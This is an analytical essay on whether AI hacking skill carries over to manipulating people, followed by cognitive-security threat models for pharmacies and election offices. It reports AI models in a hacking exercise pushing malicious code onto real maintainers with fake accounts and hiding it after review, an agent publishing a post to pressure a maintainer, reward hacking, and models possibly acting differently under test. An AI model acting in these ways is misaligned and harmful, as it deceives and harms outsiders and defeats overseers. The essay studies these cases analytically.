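Incident data show attackers still exploiting both software and people. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches, which uses data up to October 2024, before the current models existed, found that intruders got in through software flaws in about 20 per cent of breaches, roughly a third more than a year earlier, and through stolen or guessed passwords in about 22 per cent. People's mistakes or actions played some part in about 60 per cent of all breaches, so deception and carelessness were still useful to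 attackers even as attacks on software grew.

More recent evidence suggests that hackers often need only old weaknesses. The hackers in the FBI's October 2026 warning used software flaws recorded between 2014 and 2023 and tried common passwords on many accounts, which required no new exploit or clever deception. The abuse reports that Happe and colleagues reviewed show criminals using AI for both phishing and malicious software.

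The yearly count of flaws slightly favours the prediction that exploits will be cheap. If the exploited share has stayed near 1.4 per cent while the total has doubled, attackers are using about twice as many flaws as before, the opposite of what we would expect if better software were already driving them away. But this doesn't show that deception has become unnecessary. The PHP flaws are also a reason for caution about exploits, because decoy servers had recorded more than 50,000 requests by 26 October, while GreyNoise's count of successes three days later was six.

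On current data, attacks on software seem to be growing while attackers continue to deceive people. A firmer answer would require figures from the same organisations before and after they hardened their systems, to check whether fraud rose as break-ins fell.

The two predictions also apply only to attackers whose goal is to get into a computer. An attacker who wants people to believe a false story still has to deceive them after the break-in, however easy it was. Hacking helps this attacker deceive people, because a stolen mailbox makes an impostor more convincing and a hijacked news site provides readers who already trust it. Easier break-ins would therefore lead to more deception, even if fraudsters sent fewer phishing emails. Breach statistics would not show this increase, because they record how intruders got in and what they took, not what people believed afterwards.

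## Whether skill at finding software flaws carries over to people

An attacker who has broken into a mailbox still has to write a message that persuades its readers. Some writers expect AI models to become extremely good at persuasion for the same reason they became good at hacking. Quillette's *Move 37 and the Coming Mindhack* starts with a 2016 game of Go, in which the AlphaGo program played a good move against the champion Lee Sedol that commentators mistook for a blunder. Nothing in 2,500 years of human play had prepared anyone for it. The article compares the move to the old software flaws that Claude Mythos found, and predicts a similar surprise in manipulation. Its reasoning is that people may have explored only a small part of how persuasion works, even though they think they understand it.

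The argument has four premises:

1. AI models can find software flaws that experts have missed for years.
2. Human minds also have flaws that nobody has found.
3. The kind of search that finds flaws in software would find them in minds.
4. An attacker who knew such a flaw would have much more influence than existing tricks give.

The first is true. One of the flaws Mythos found was 16 years old, in code that automated testing tools had run five million times. The other three are less certain.

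### Undiscovered weaknesses

Bruce Schneier has long argued that people can hack any system of rules. Schneier (2026), in *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*, cites a definition of a hack as something "that a system permits, but is unanticipated and unwanted by the designers". This covers tax loopholes as well as software exploits, and he expects AI models to find loopholes in tax codes, financial regulations and politics. He extends the idea to human cognition in a single sentence. He had been more open about the difficulty in Berghel (2024), *Bruce Schneier on AI Security (Interview)*, where he called this extension "probably my biggest stretch". As examples, he said that social media hacks people's emotional rewards and that fake news hacks their trust in authority.

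Nobody designed the mind, so the definition doesn't strictly apply to it. But people share weaknesses, such as a tendency to give the tempting wrong answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle, and psychologists have no reason to think they have found them all.

Quillette's main example of a discovery showed how to exploit a weakness that researchers already knew about. In 2013 the website Upworthy tested large numbers of headlines on its readers and arrived at formulas such as "You Won't Believe What Happens Next". The behavioural economist George Loewenstein had suggested in 1994 that headlines might have more impact if they provoked curiosity. Similarly, developers who trained chatbots on people's preferences made them flatter users, but people knew about flattery long before computers existed.

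Some writers on AI safety describe weaknesses in the brain as "zero-days", a term for software flaws that attackers can use before the software's owners know about them. One proposed example is that people avoid an idea after ridiculed figures adopt it, so a government could suppress a true claim by getting such figures to promote it. That might work, but it is an old trick called guilt by association. The second premise is therefore plausible, but the usual examples are known weaknesses that somebody has learned to exploit more efficiently.

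### What the search depends on

An AI model looking for a software flaw reads the code, guesses where it might fail, attacks a copy of the program and checks whether the attack worked. If it didn't, the model tries something else. This method is productive because of several features of software, few of which people share.

| What helps the search | Software | People |
|---|---|---|
| Readable code | Often public | No; a model has only what people write, say and do |
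| A private copy to test on | Yes | No, unless a simulation can stand in for them |
| Instant pass or fail | Usually | For clicks and payments, yes; for beliefs, rarely |
| Unlimited retries | Yes; the attacker resets the copy | Not on one person, who may remember and warn others |
| The same flaw on many machines | Yes; the copies are identical | Partly; many people share a weakness, but to different degrees |

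Go is much more like software than like persuasion. Quillette notes that AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, learned from the rules alone for three days and then beat the earlier program 100 games to nil. This was possible because the rules of Go are short and complete, the program could play itself as often as it liked, and the final score always showed who had won. Persuasion has no complete rules or final score, so AlphaGo's success is weak evidence about persuasion.

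Law falls between software and people. In *AIs Hacking the Law*, Schneier (2026) quotes German researchers who used language models to find a substantial number of weaknesses in German law, none of them previously recorded as far as the researchers know. A model can read a statute much as it reads a program. But the researchers note that courts neutralize most exploits through interpretation. Nobody can be sure a loophole works until someone relies on it and a judge rules, which can take years, and the judge may close it in the same ruling. Similarly, a person who senses a trick can reject a conclusion without being able to say what is wrong with the argument.

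The last row of the table best supports the transfer argument. In the British persuasion experiments, personal information about the listener added less than half a point, so a generic message works about as well as a tailored one. That suggests people's responses have a lot in common. However, even the strongest messages in those experiments moved people's average opinion only part of the way, while a software exploit can give an attacker control of every machine that runs the faulty version.

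None of the five features is essential. Hackers find flaws in programs whose code they can't read, and confidence tricksters learned to exploit people without a private copy of anyone. But the tricksters took many years to learn this, while AI models have found software flaws in weeks.

### What it costs to learn whether a message works

An attacker can confirm a software exploit by running it once. To confirm that a message changes minds, the attacker has to compare people who saw it with people who didn't, because opinions vary for many other reasons. Suppose that half the public would answer yes to some question, and that a message raises the share by *d*. The number of people needed in each group is about

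n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.25 / d² = 3.92 / d²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent when the message has no effect. The 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the shift if it is real. The 0.25 is the variance of yes-or-no answers when opinion is evenly split.

| True shift | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | about 390 |
| 5 points | about 1,600 |
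| 2 points | about 9,800 |
| 1 point | about 39,000 |

Each time the shift to be detected halves, the test needs four times as many people. Detecting a one-point shift takes about 78,000 people across the two groups, slightly more than took part in all of the 2025 British experiments. At £2 a person, the test would cost about £157,000.

A search also has to try many messages. Testing 1,000 of them for a one-point effect would take some 39 million people, even if all the messages shared one comparison group. If none of the messages worked, about 25 would still appear to work by chance.

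Attackers can test messages on fewer people by dropping weak messages early and tolerating some false alarms, since a useless message may do them little harm. They can also ask people for ratings from 0 to 100 before and after the message. If unrelated factors make the changes in ratings vary with a standard deviation of about 20 points, detecting an average change of one point still takes roughly 6,300 people per group, whereas a software test needs a single run.

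An experiment would need fewer than 20 people in each group to detect a message that moved the yes vote by 50 points. None of the persuasion experiments found an average effect close to that size. The British team also came close to running an automated search, so its results bear on a possible objection from Quillette, that researchers have tested only the kinds of message people thought of. The team's reward model, which picked the most persuasive of the drafted replies at every turn, added at most 2.3 points. This search didn't find a hidden flaw that overwhelms people, though a longer one might do better.

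### Platforms with millions of users

Large platforms can afford these numbers. A service with 100 million daily users could test about 2,500 messages at once for a one-point effect.

Such a service can quickly measure clicks, purchases, and how long people stay on its pages. Upworthy could tell from clicks which headlines drew readers, but not what those readers believed afterwards. To learn that, a platform has to ask people or infer it from what they do later. Adding users to a test doesn't make slow effects appear sooner. If habitually relying on a chatbot takes six months to weaken someone's judgment, the effect takes six months to observe, however many people are in the test.

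The search argument is therefore strongest for capturing attention and encouraging habits. Search can also produce these effects without anyone intending them. Schneier discusses "reward hacking", in which an AI system achieves its stated goal in a way its designers didn't intend. A researcher tried to train a robot vacuum cleaner not to bump into things, and it learned to drive backwards because it had no sensors at the back. Similarly, a chatbot rewarded for long conversations could end up exploiting lonely users. Schneier considers accidental hacks like this more dangerous than deliberate ones because people might never notice them.

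This route to harm is more convincing than the one Quillette describes, and it has little to do with hacking skill. Training on approval produced flattery even in models that were poor at breaking into computers.

### Simulated people

AI models that simulate people could supply most of what the search lacks. They respond instantly, the experimenter can reset them to erase earlier trials, and they don't complain. Even an inaccurate simulation might save an attacker a lot of work. Suppose that one message in 10,000 moves opinion by 10 points, and that a simulation picks it out nine times in ten but also wrongly picks 1 per cent of the others. The attacker then has about 100 messages to test on real people. At 390 people per message, that takes about 39,000 people, compared with 3.9 million for testing all 10,000.

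The example assumes that the simulation's mistakes are random, but a determined search is likely to find and exploit them. Schneier recounts an evolution experiment in which an AI made itself so tall that it could cross a distant finish line by falling over. A search for persuasive messages could likewise settle on ones that work only on the AI model playing the voter. Simulated voters can also have errors built in, like the civilians in *IO Factory*, whose beliefs respond to a reworded post as if it were new.

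AI safety researchers disagree about whether to build such simulations. Supporters want to use them to test whether a chatbot flatters or misleads users before releasing it. Critics object that a good simulation of how AI affects people would also help someone learn to use AI to influence them. Any test accurate enough to detect a dangerous effect might also be accurate enough to train a model to produce it.

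Supporters reply that the simulated person only has to be realistic enough to make the chatbot behave as it would with a human, and doesn't need to reproduce the effects of months of conversation. They accept that an unscrupulous company could use simulations to provoke the short-term responses it wants, but such a company could already experiment on its own users. Evaluators gain more, because simulations let them compare different companies' models under the same conditions without a large user base.

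That is a good answer for the case of large companies. It is weaker for a small propaganda group, which also has no user base and would gain the same advantage as the evaluators. The answer also depends on keeping the simulations crude, and studying long-term harm would require much more faithful ones or real volunteers. Using volunteers raises ethical problems, since few people would agree to spend months with a chatbot that might make them delusional. One alternative is to pay some randomly chosen users to stop using a chatbot and then observe how they change, as economists have done with Facebook.

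### Attacks on software that went through a person

Security researcher Thomas Ptacek, quoted in Quillette, says that "a scarcity of elite attention" has protected most software, because few people had the skill to break it and they were busy elsewhere. The same scarcity may have protected most people, who have never had a skilled manipulator spend months on them. If AI makes that kind of attention widely available, attackers can do more harm with well-known tricks. Three cases involving volunteers who maintain free software suggest how this could happen.

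Most versions of Linux include a compression program called XZ Utils. In 2022 Lasse Collin maintained it more or less alone. Several accounts, probably false identities run by the same people, complained about slow progress and pressed him to share control. Collin answered that he had long-term mental health problems and that XZ was an unpaid hobby. A helpful contributor who called himself Jia Tan became a co-maintainer, and in early 2024 released versions with a hidden back door. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it in March 2024 after noticing that logins took about half a second longer than they should. The back door had reached mainly test versions of Linux. The deception did not require AI, and nobody has publicly established who was behind it.

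In February 2026, an AI agent offered a change to matplotlib, a popular program for drawing graphs. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project wanted a human contributor for that task. The agent then researched his past work and published a blog post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity. It later posted an apology, and the project still did not accept the change. The proposed code seems to have been harmless, and outsiders can't be sure how much the agent's owner directed. But the agent had found a way to put pressure on the person who rejected its work.

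The most closely studied case happened during a hacking exercise that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran 122 times in July 2026 with seven AI models, as described in its *Incident Report*. Each model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the internet connected and switched off the safeguards that developers use against hacking. In 10 runs, models took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

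In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried the permitted methods, failed, and turned to a real developer's program unrelated to the exercise. It submitted malicious code and used fake accounts to urge the maintainer to accept it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that when a human reviewer raised problems, Mythos 5 called them an "honest mistake" and appeared to correct the code while trying to put the malicious part back. It continued until the run reached its length limit.

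The deception failed. A member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it in a secure, isolated environment, and the maintainer never approved it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that nobody came to real-world harm, but AISI judged that several cases came close to causing harm because only human vigilance prevented it.

AISI had not told Mythos 5 to deceive anyone, and attributes the deception to persistence. The task was hard, faulty instructions made it look impossible in some runs, and the model kept looking for another way to complete it. But Mythos 5 also used deception in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

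### What the July test measured

In AISI's follow-up investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) looked at why Mythos 5 carried on. They replayed the incident from just before the model submitted the malicious code, with simulated replies in place of the internet. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 usually acknowledged, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every replay. When they also added a section with an instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

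Mythos 5 often justified itself by claiming that the maintainer was simulated, but its reasons were poor and don't suggest special insight into people. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human developers who use such assistants have the same file. All the invalid reasons that Järviniemi and colleagues recorded favoured carrying on. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the likely motive was to finish the task.

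They then put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each one tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
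| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

These figures measure how readily a model tries, not how well it would deceive a real maintainer, because the scenarios contained no real people. Mythos 5.1 almost never tried, though it probably still had its predecessor's ability. When they stopped, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, whereas Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account.

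According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that improved training may have helped the newer Claude models behave better, while AISI can't rule out that they did so because they recognised a test. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) in only 2 per cent of runs, and the newer Claude models did so much more often.

The problem extends beyond one developer. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model also created fake identities, and attacked more often than its predecessors. But in 89 per cent of runs the model stated in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it may behave differently when it believes the people are real.

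### General abilities and a skill of mind-hacking

Mythos 5 used much the same approach as the people behind the XZ Utils backdoor. Both used false supporters, pressure and plausible excuses, and neither depended on an unknown flaw in the mind. The people were more skilled, spending over two years earning Collin's trust, while the AI's activity lasted at most a few days and made outsiders suspicious.

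A person who spends five hours a week for two years on one maintainer puts in about 520 hours. An AI agent could do the same work on hundreds of projects at once. Suppose each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success. An attacker who tries 100 maintainers has a 63 per cent chance that at least one gives in, and with 300 the chance is 95 per cent. The attacker can retry on a new person each time, which restores one of the features that make software easy to search. This works for break-ins, which may need only one person to make a mistake, but an attacker who wants to change what a whole population believes has to succeed with a large share of it.

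Planning, fluent writing, keeping several identities consistent and trying again after a failure are general abilities that help with hacking, deception and honest work. Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically to hack, so its hacking skill probably came largely from such abilities. For the same reason, later models may well improve at both hacking and deception, but that wouldn't show that one skill had produced the other.

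Some of a hacker's skill seems likely to carry over to the procedures that people follow. XZ Utils was vulnerable partly because a volunteer was exhausted and partly because one trusted contributor could release code to much of the world. A model could spot the second weakness by reading the project's public pages, much as it reads a statute or a program. It could look for gaps in companies' rules for approving payments or resetting passwords in the same way. Finding such gaps is close to what these models already do well, but persuading the clerk who applies the rules is a separate task.

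To test whether skill at finding software flaws carries over to people, researchers could train two copies of a model in the same way, except that one also practises finding software flaws, and then compare how well each persuades people. Comparing models that are good at hacking with models that are poor at it wouldn't settle the question, because the better hacker is usually more capable in other ways too. Detecting a 10-percentage-point gain in persuasiveness on an evenly split question would take about 390 people per copy, while detecting a one-point gain would take about 39,000 per copy.

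## What a cognitive-security threat model has to contain

Old tricks work well enough for a manipulator who can use an AI model to repeat them with little effort, so the manipulator does not need an undiscovered flaw in the mind. Some harm also occurs without a manipulator. A list of tricks is therefore a poor basis for protecting people's judgment. The four questions of any threat model still apply, but human reasoning has no access rules, log or backup, so whoever writes the threat model has to find a substitute for each.

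### What to protect

"Protect the pharmacist's judgment" is too vague to act on. At least five things can fail separately:

- Accurate beliefs: the pharmacist may think that a safe drug is dangerous.
- Attention: the pharmacist may know the right dose but miss one important warning among 200 trivial ones.
- Reasoning skill: the pharmacist may be unable to work out a dose when the software is down.
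- Trust relations: the pharmacist may believe an impostor, or stop believing the medicines regulator.
- Group decision procedures: the pharmacy may require two people to check every dangerous drug, and both may ask the same AI assistant.

An attacker can damage a group's procedures without changing what anyone believes about the world. *CATv.2.0*, a draft catalogue from the Cognitive Attack Taxonomy, cites a 1944 American sabotage manual that advised agents to "insist on doing everything through 'channels'".

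People can trust sources too much or too little. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research organisation, warns that people surrounded by AI-made material may stop believing any source, and that some adversaries want this to happen. If a threat model counted only false beliefs, this loss of trust would look like an improvement, because people who reject every source also reject the false ones.

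*CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities* adds trust and autonomy to the classic computer security properties of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Trust here means that somebody has validated a claim to knowledge, and autonomy means that people keep their say in decisions that an AI system helps to make. The paper is mainly about protecting the AI system's reasoning, but both additions also apply to protecting the people who use it.

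### Sources of harm, entry points and weaknesses

The pharmacist might get incorrect dosage information from a criminal, a company that trained its chatbot to please users, a colleague who misread a label, or an old web page. The harm to the patient is the same in each case, but the threat model should still record the source because a criminal, unlike an old web page, will look for a way around the next defence.

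Intent is sometimes hard to classify. The taxonomy's draft describes a "digital twin", an AI copy of an employee made without consent, which emails company information to the employee it imitates. This exposes the company's secrets, but it is unclear whether anyone meant harm.

Often nobody knows who is behind a manipulation campaign. *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (2026) proposes that analysts group related accounts, stories, timings and technical traces into an "information manipulation set", which they can treat as one suspected operation before they know who runs it. This is better than judging each post separately, since a deceptive and harmful operation may spread posts that are true and harmless on their own.

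Entry points include everything the pharmacist reads, hears or consults, and whatever those sources rely on. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, October 2026) reported on more than 3,000 guides that six chatbots had written for addresses across the United States. The chatbots often made mistakes because they cited inaccurate websites, which seemed to be partly AI-generated. Readers could pick up those sites' errors without visiting them.

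HSToday's *The Human-AI Cognitive Relationship* argues that governments built their defences for influence that moves through networks and public posts, where investigators can see it. A chatbot's advice to one person in a private conversation is hard to monitor because it leaves no such trail.

In *An Introduction of System-Scientific Approaches to Cognitive Security*, Huang and Zhu (2023) look for weaknesses by examining what can go wrong at each stage as the mind processes information.

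| Stage | Weakness | How an attacker can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | People misread what they see | A forged page with few visible faults |
| Attention | It weakens under load and fatigue | A flood of false alarms that hides a real attack |
| Memory | People forget, and misremember sources | Rare attacks, which find people out of practice |
| Mental operations | Shortcuts such as deferring to authority | A message that claims to come from an administrator |

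Most of these weaknesses are abilities that are useful in other circumstances. A pharmacist who stopped deferring to authority would also ignore a genuine safety notice from the regulator. BSides Las Vegas' *Hacking Things That Think* (2024), a summary of a conference talk about an earlier version of the taxonomy, therefore calls cognitive vulnerabilities "potentialities for misuse". They can't be patched like software, so the threat model has to record the circumstances that make them dangerous, such as a deadline or the lack of a second source.

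Experience can be one of those circumstances. Allred and colleagues point out that experts under time pressure recognise a familiar pattern and consider few alternatives. This is fast and usually right, but an attacker who knows the pattern can imitate it.

### From exposure to action

A false claim does damage in stages. A person comes across it, pays attention, judges it, decides what to do, acts, and perhaps passes it on. Some people drop out at each stage, and each stage is a chance to intervene.

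Allred and colleagues modeled this sequence mathematically. In the model, a person combines earlier beliefs with new information, using a version of Bayes' rule that accounts for limited attention and the source's credibility. The person then weighs possible actions by their likely gains and losses, which feelings and goals can distort. A source the person doesn't trust at all won't change their beliefs, even when it is right, so an attacker can do harm by discrediting an honest source without lying about the subject itself.

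The model also explains why people share stories that they think are false. In a simplified version with invented values, someone is 80 per cent sure that a story is false, and sharing a story is worth 1 if it is true and −1 if it is false. Sharing then has an expected value of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the person does not share the story. If joining in the conversation is itself worth 0.7, the total rises to 0.1 and the person shares it. Teaching this person to spot falsehoods would achieve little, because they already think the story is probably false.

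Some attacks skip a stage. A blackmail victim acts without believing anything false, and someone who can't find the right instructions in a mass of useless messages may do nothing. The model needs to allow for these cases, or analysts using it will look for a false belief that isn't there.

### A baseline and a definition of compromise

Cybersecurity staff can compare a damaged file with a clean copy, but nobody has a copy of the pharmacist's mind from before other people influenced it, so the baseline has to be a comparison that somebody can make. It could be the same people's earlier performance, the performance of similar people not exposed to the influence, or what the same people could do with the best practical alternative.

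The choice of baseline can determine whether an assistant counts as harmful or helpful. In the experiments on sycophancy, an agreeable assistant seemed to leave people worse off than a candid one would, but slightly more accurate than they would have been with no assistant.

Given a baseline, a threat model could count people's judgment on a stated set of questions as compromised if an influence makes their answers or actions less accurate than the baseline by more than a stated margin, or makes them less able to find and correct their mistakes. For the pharmacy, the questions could be dose checks and the margin five missed errors in every hundred.

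Limiting the definition to a "stated set of questions" keeps opinions out of it. An election office can protect people's knowledge of where to vote without taking a view on how they should vote, but if it tried to protect them from bad political arguments, it would end up judging those arguments.

Some good information also has to be available. Allred and colleagues argue that a test of discernment means little without it. A pharmacist who has never had access to a reliable drug guide is uninformed, which is a different problem from poor discernment.

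### Detection, slow damage and shared failure

People can't reliably report that somebody has misled them, but they rarely lose all ability to notice a mistake. A pharmacist who has been misled about one drug can still read a laboratory result about it. The evidence has to come from something the influence hasn't affected, such as test cases with known answers, a colleague who uses different sources, or notes the pharmacist made before the claim appeared.

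Detecting slow damage requires a fixed baseline. Suppose the pharmacist catches 95 of every 100 planted dosing errors, and the figure falls by half a point a week. In a test of 100 errors, chance alone typically moves the score by about two points, so comparing it with the previous week's score won't reveal the decline. After 26 weeks the figure is 82, and comparing it with the original 95 makes the decline obvious.

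Repetition can also do damage slowly. In a simulation by Allred and colleagues, a slight tendency to assume that statements are true was enough to make a repeated statement seem truer each time, because each round started from the conclusion of the last. The results closely matched an earlier experiment with people (R² = 0.86, where 1 is a perfect fit).

The average number of mistakes doesn't show whether people make them independently or all at once. Suppose each of 10,000 voters has a 1 per cent chance of getting the wrong election date. If their mistakes are independent, about 100 voters will be wrong, and rarely more than 130. If they all rely on one assistant that has a 1 per cent chance of giving everyone the wrong date, usually nobody will be wrong, but one time in a hundred all 10,000 will be. The average is 100 in both cases. An election office can deal with 100 confused voters on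 the day, but it needs a separate plan for 10,000.

### Recovery

Correcting a belief is only part of recovery. The pharmacist who wrongly told patients to stop taking a drug has to find those patients, warn the colleagues who heard the same story, and reconsider any decisions based on it. A record of who relied on what makes this much easier. The pharmacist also has to decide how far to trust the source in future, since ignoring a good journal because of one bad article would be a further loss.

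Some actions can be reversed only before a deadline. The model should include that deadline for each type of harm, because a later correction is of no use to the person who acted.

### What existing frameworks cover

DISARM is a public catalogue of disinformation techniques, modelled on similar catalogues of hacking techniques. It covers the planning, preparation and execution of a campaign and the assessment of its results, and a companion list sets out possible responses. Its shared terms help analysts compare campaigns. But it only catalogues what campaigners do, so it doesn't cover an out-of-date chatbot answer, which has no campaigner behind it. It also doesn't measure how the material affects readers' judgment.

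The Cognitive Attack Taxonomy is broader. By 2024 it had more than 350 entries, according to BSides Las Vegas, covering attacks on people, AI systems and even other living things. Each entry has fields for how the attack works, what strengthens or weakens it, how well established it is and whether anyone has used it in practice. The scale can be a single victim, a campaign or a contest between states. The new draft arranges attacks in four layers:

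1. Structure, the physical basis of thought. In 2019, somebody targeted the Epilepsy Foundation's Twitter account with flashing images designed to cause seizures.
2. Cognition, or how a mind interprets what it receives.
3. Networks, the informal trust between people.
4. Policy, the formal rules of organisations and states.

The Cognitive Attack Taxonomy's policy layer is useful because most other schemes ignore procedures. But the taxonomy is so broad that some of the things it covers, such as flashing images and office bureaucracy, have almost no defences in common. Each entry records that a trick exists, without estimating how likely it is or how much harm it would do to a particular pharmacy. The taxonomy is best used as a checklist for finding forgotten entry points and weaknesses.

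*A Taxonomy of Cognitive Security* (Schneier, 2026) lists the five levels of K. Melton's scheme as the sensory interface, the neurocompiler, the mind kernel, the mesh and the cultural substrate. The sensory interface takes in light and sound. The neurocompiler interprets them before the person is aware of it, which is roughly what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1 thinking. Deliberate thought happens in the mind kernel. The other two levels extend the scheme to groups and culture.

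Schneier found the scheme compelling, but one of his readers objected that comparing brains with computers causes more confusion than clarity. Another pointed out that testing people for such weaknesses could itself become manipulation. The evidence also fits poorly with Melton's claim that most successful attacks occur in the neurocompiler, before conscious thought. In the persuasion experiments, factual claims produced most of the effect and stories produced little. The levels are a reminder that influence can act at several depths, but they don't provide a baseline or a way to measure harm.

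The model by Allred and colleagues does provide measures of discernment, actions and sharing. It describes the path from exposure to action better than the other frameworks do, and it doesn't require an adversary. But it treats beliefs, attitudes and trust only as influences on the outcome, so a population that had lost faith in every official source would count as harmed only once its discernment or actions got worse. The model also offers little on recovery.

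Yin and Heng's group at Stanford has proposed a programme for AI research. Its conference paper, *Position*, calls for descriptions of attacks and defences precise enough to test, along with measures of their effect on people. Yin and Heng name four measures (conversion, persistence, dependence and provenance) without defining them in their announcement. The ordinary meanings of the words suggest these questions:

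| Measure | Likely question | An example from earlier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion | How many people change their minds or behaviour, and by how much? | Political opinions moved 9.4 points on average |
| Persistence | How long does the change last? | 36 to 42 per cent of it remained after a month |
| Dependence | How well do people manage without the source? | Accuracy without the AI fell over four weeks in a small study |
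| Provenance | Can people find out where a claim came from? | Research agents rarely looked for independent evidence |

Persistence and dependence fill gaps in the other frameworks, but none of the four assesses accuracy. A conversation that talks somebody out of a conspiracy theory could have the same conversion and persistence as one that talks somebody into it, so an evaluator would need to add the tests of discernment that Allred and colleagues propose. The Stanford group also treats the subject as a problem of adversarial robustness, meaning how well something holds up against an opponent trying to make it fail. This approach suits deliberate attacks better than accidents, although a measure of dependence would catch some of both.

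Yin and Heng also plan an inventory of features in AI products that somebody could abuse, modelled on the public list of software flaws. Ginis and Klein suggest a shared registry of manipulation techniques. The inventory of features looks easier to act on because a company can close an entry by changing its product, for example by making a chatbot stop flattering its users. A registry entry recording that people respond to flattery could never be closed.

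### The partial models of AI developers

AI developers use narrower threat models that focus on extreme harm. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It lists four risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and cyberattacks. It describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of what people believe or do, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. Long conversations and influence that people can't detect are particular concerns. Under the Act as passed, the European Commission could enforce the underlying obligations from August 2026.

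Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets "critical capability levels", levels of ability at which, without extra safeguards, a model could cause severe harm. A model reaches the level for manipulation if somebody could use it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and doing so would be likely to cause severe harm.

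OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The first version, from December 2023, had tracked it as one of four dangerous abilities. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. To be tracked under the new version, a risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy.

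The last condition excludes most of the harm cognitive security addresses, because damage to judgment is usually slow and at least partly reversible. A few months later, however, OpenAI signed the EU's code, which requires it to assess manipulation. Both companies revise their frameworks often, so later versions may treat these points differently.

All three documents focus on a powerful ability to manipulate. A chatbot without that ability would pass even if it mistakenly sent voters to the wrong building. That is reasonable in a framework for catastrophes, and a company can deal with ordinary faults elsewhere, as OpenAI promised to do with sycophancy. But an election office can't assume that a model is safe for its voters just because it passed an assessment for harmful manipulation.

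### An election office in the week before a vote

Imagine a county election office in the United States, seven days before a vote. Its staff write three threat models.

| | Cybersecurity | OPSEC | Cognitive security |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to protect | The voter roll, website, email and counting systems | Ballot delivery routes, staff members' home addresses, gaps in staffing | Voters' knowledge of where, when and how to vote; staff judgment; justified trust in the office |
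| Sources of harm | Intruders, careless staff, faulty equipment | People who want to disrupt the vote and are watching | Liars, old web pages, faulty chatbots, helpful neighbours |
| Entry points | Stolen passwords, unpatched software | Staff posts online, rotas, regular journeys | Chatbots, local groups, phone calls, forged notices, the office's own unclear letters |
| Weaknesses | One password used for several systems | Predictable routines | Little time, recent rule changes, nobody to ask at night |
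| Sign of a breach | An unexpected login or a changed record | An outsider knows something the office hasn't released | Voters' answers or journeys don't match the official list |
| Recovery | Restore the records and change the passwords | Change the route or the rota | Correct the claim and redirect people before the polls close |

Cognitive security and operational security can conflict. If a threat forces the election office to move a polling place, good OPSEC might mean saying little until the police have finished their work. But silence leaves voters and chatbots without a reliable source, and rumours can spread. The office has to decide beforehand what it will publish immediately and what it will hold back.

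To fill in the cognitive column, the staff need to know roughly how often chatbots get voting questions wrong. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a test of seven AI services for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In a sample from October, 13.9 per cent of answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. A better figure for the office to use is the 5.9 per cent of answers in the same sample that could have made somebody miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

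Gardner reports that accuracy varied widely by service, with about a third of Claude's answers on voting out of date or wrong, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said the ordinary website gave similar results.

An earlier test found a similar overall rate. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models 15 ordinary questions about voting in each of ten states, in English and Spanish, in June 2026. About 12 per cent of the English answers and 18 per cent of the Spanish ones were outdated or wrong. Two answers from Meta's model gave the wrong date for the election. The researchers asked each question only once, and they chose states with recent rule changes or disputes, so the national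 rate may be lower.

They also asked leading questions that contained false or misleading claims, for example about tampering with voter rolls. The models usually rebutted these claims, and none endorsed them more than 4 per cent of the time. The chatbots were therefore better at resisting well-known election myths than at answering plain questions about voting, so an office that tested them only for disinformation would have overestimated their reliability.

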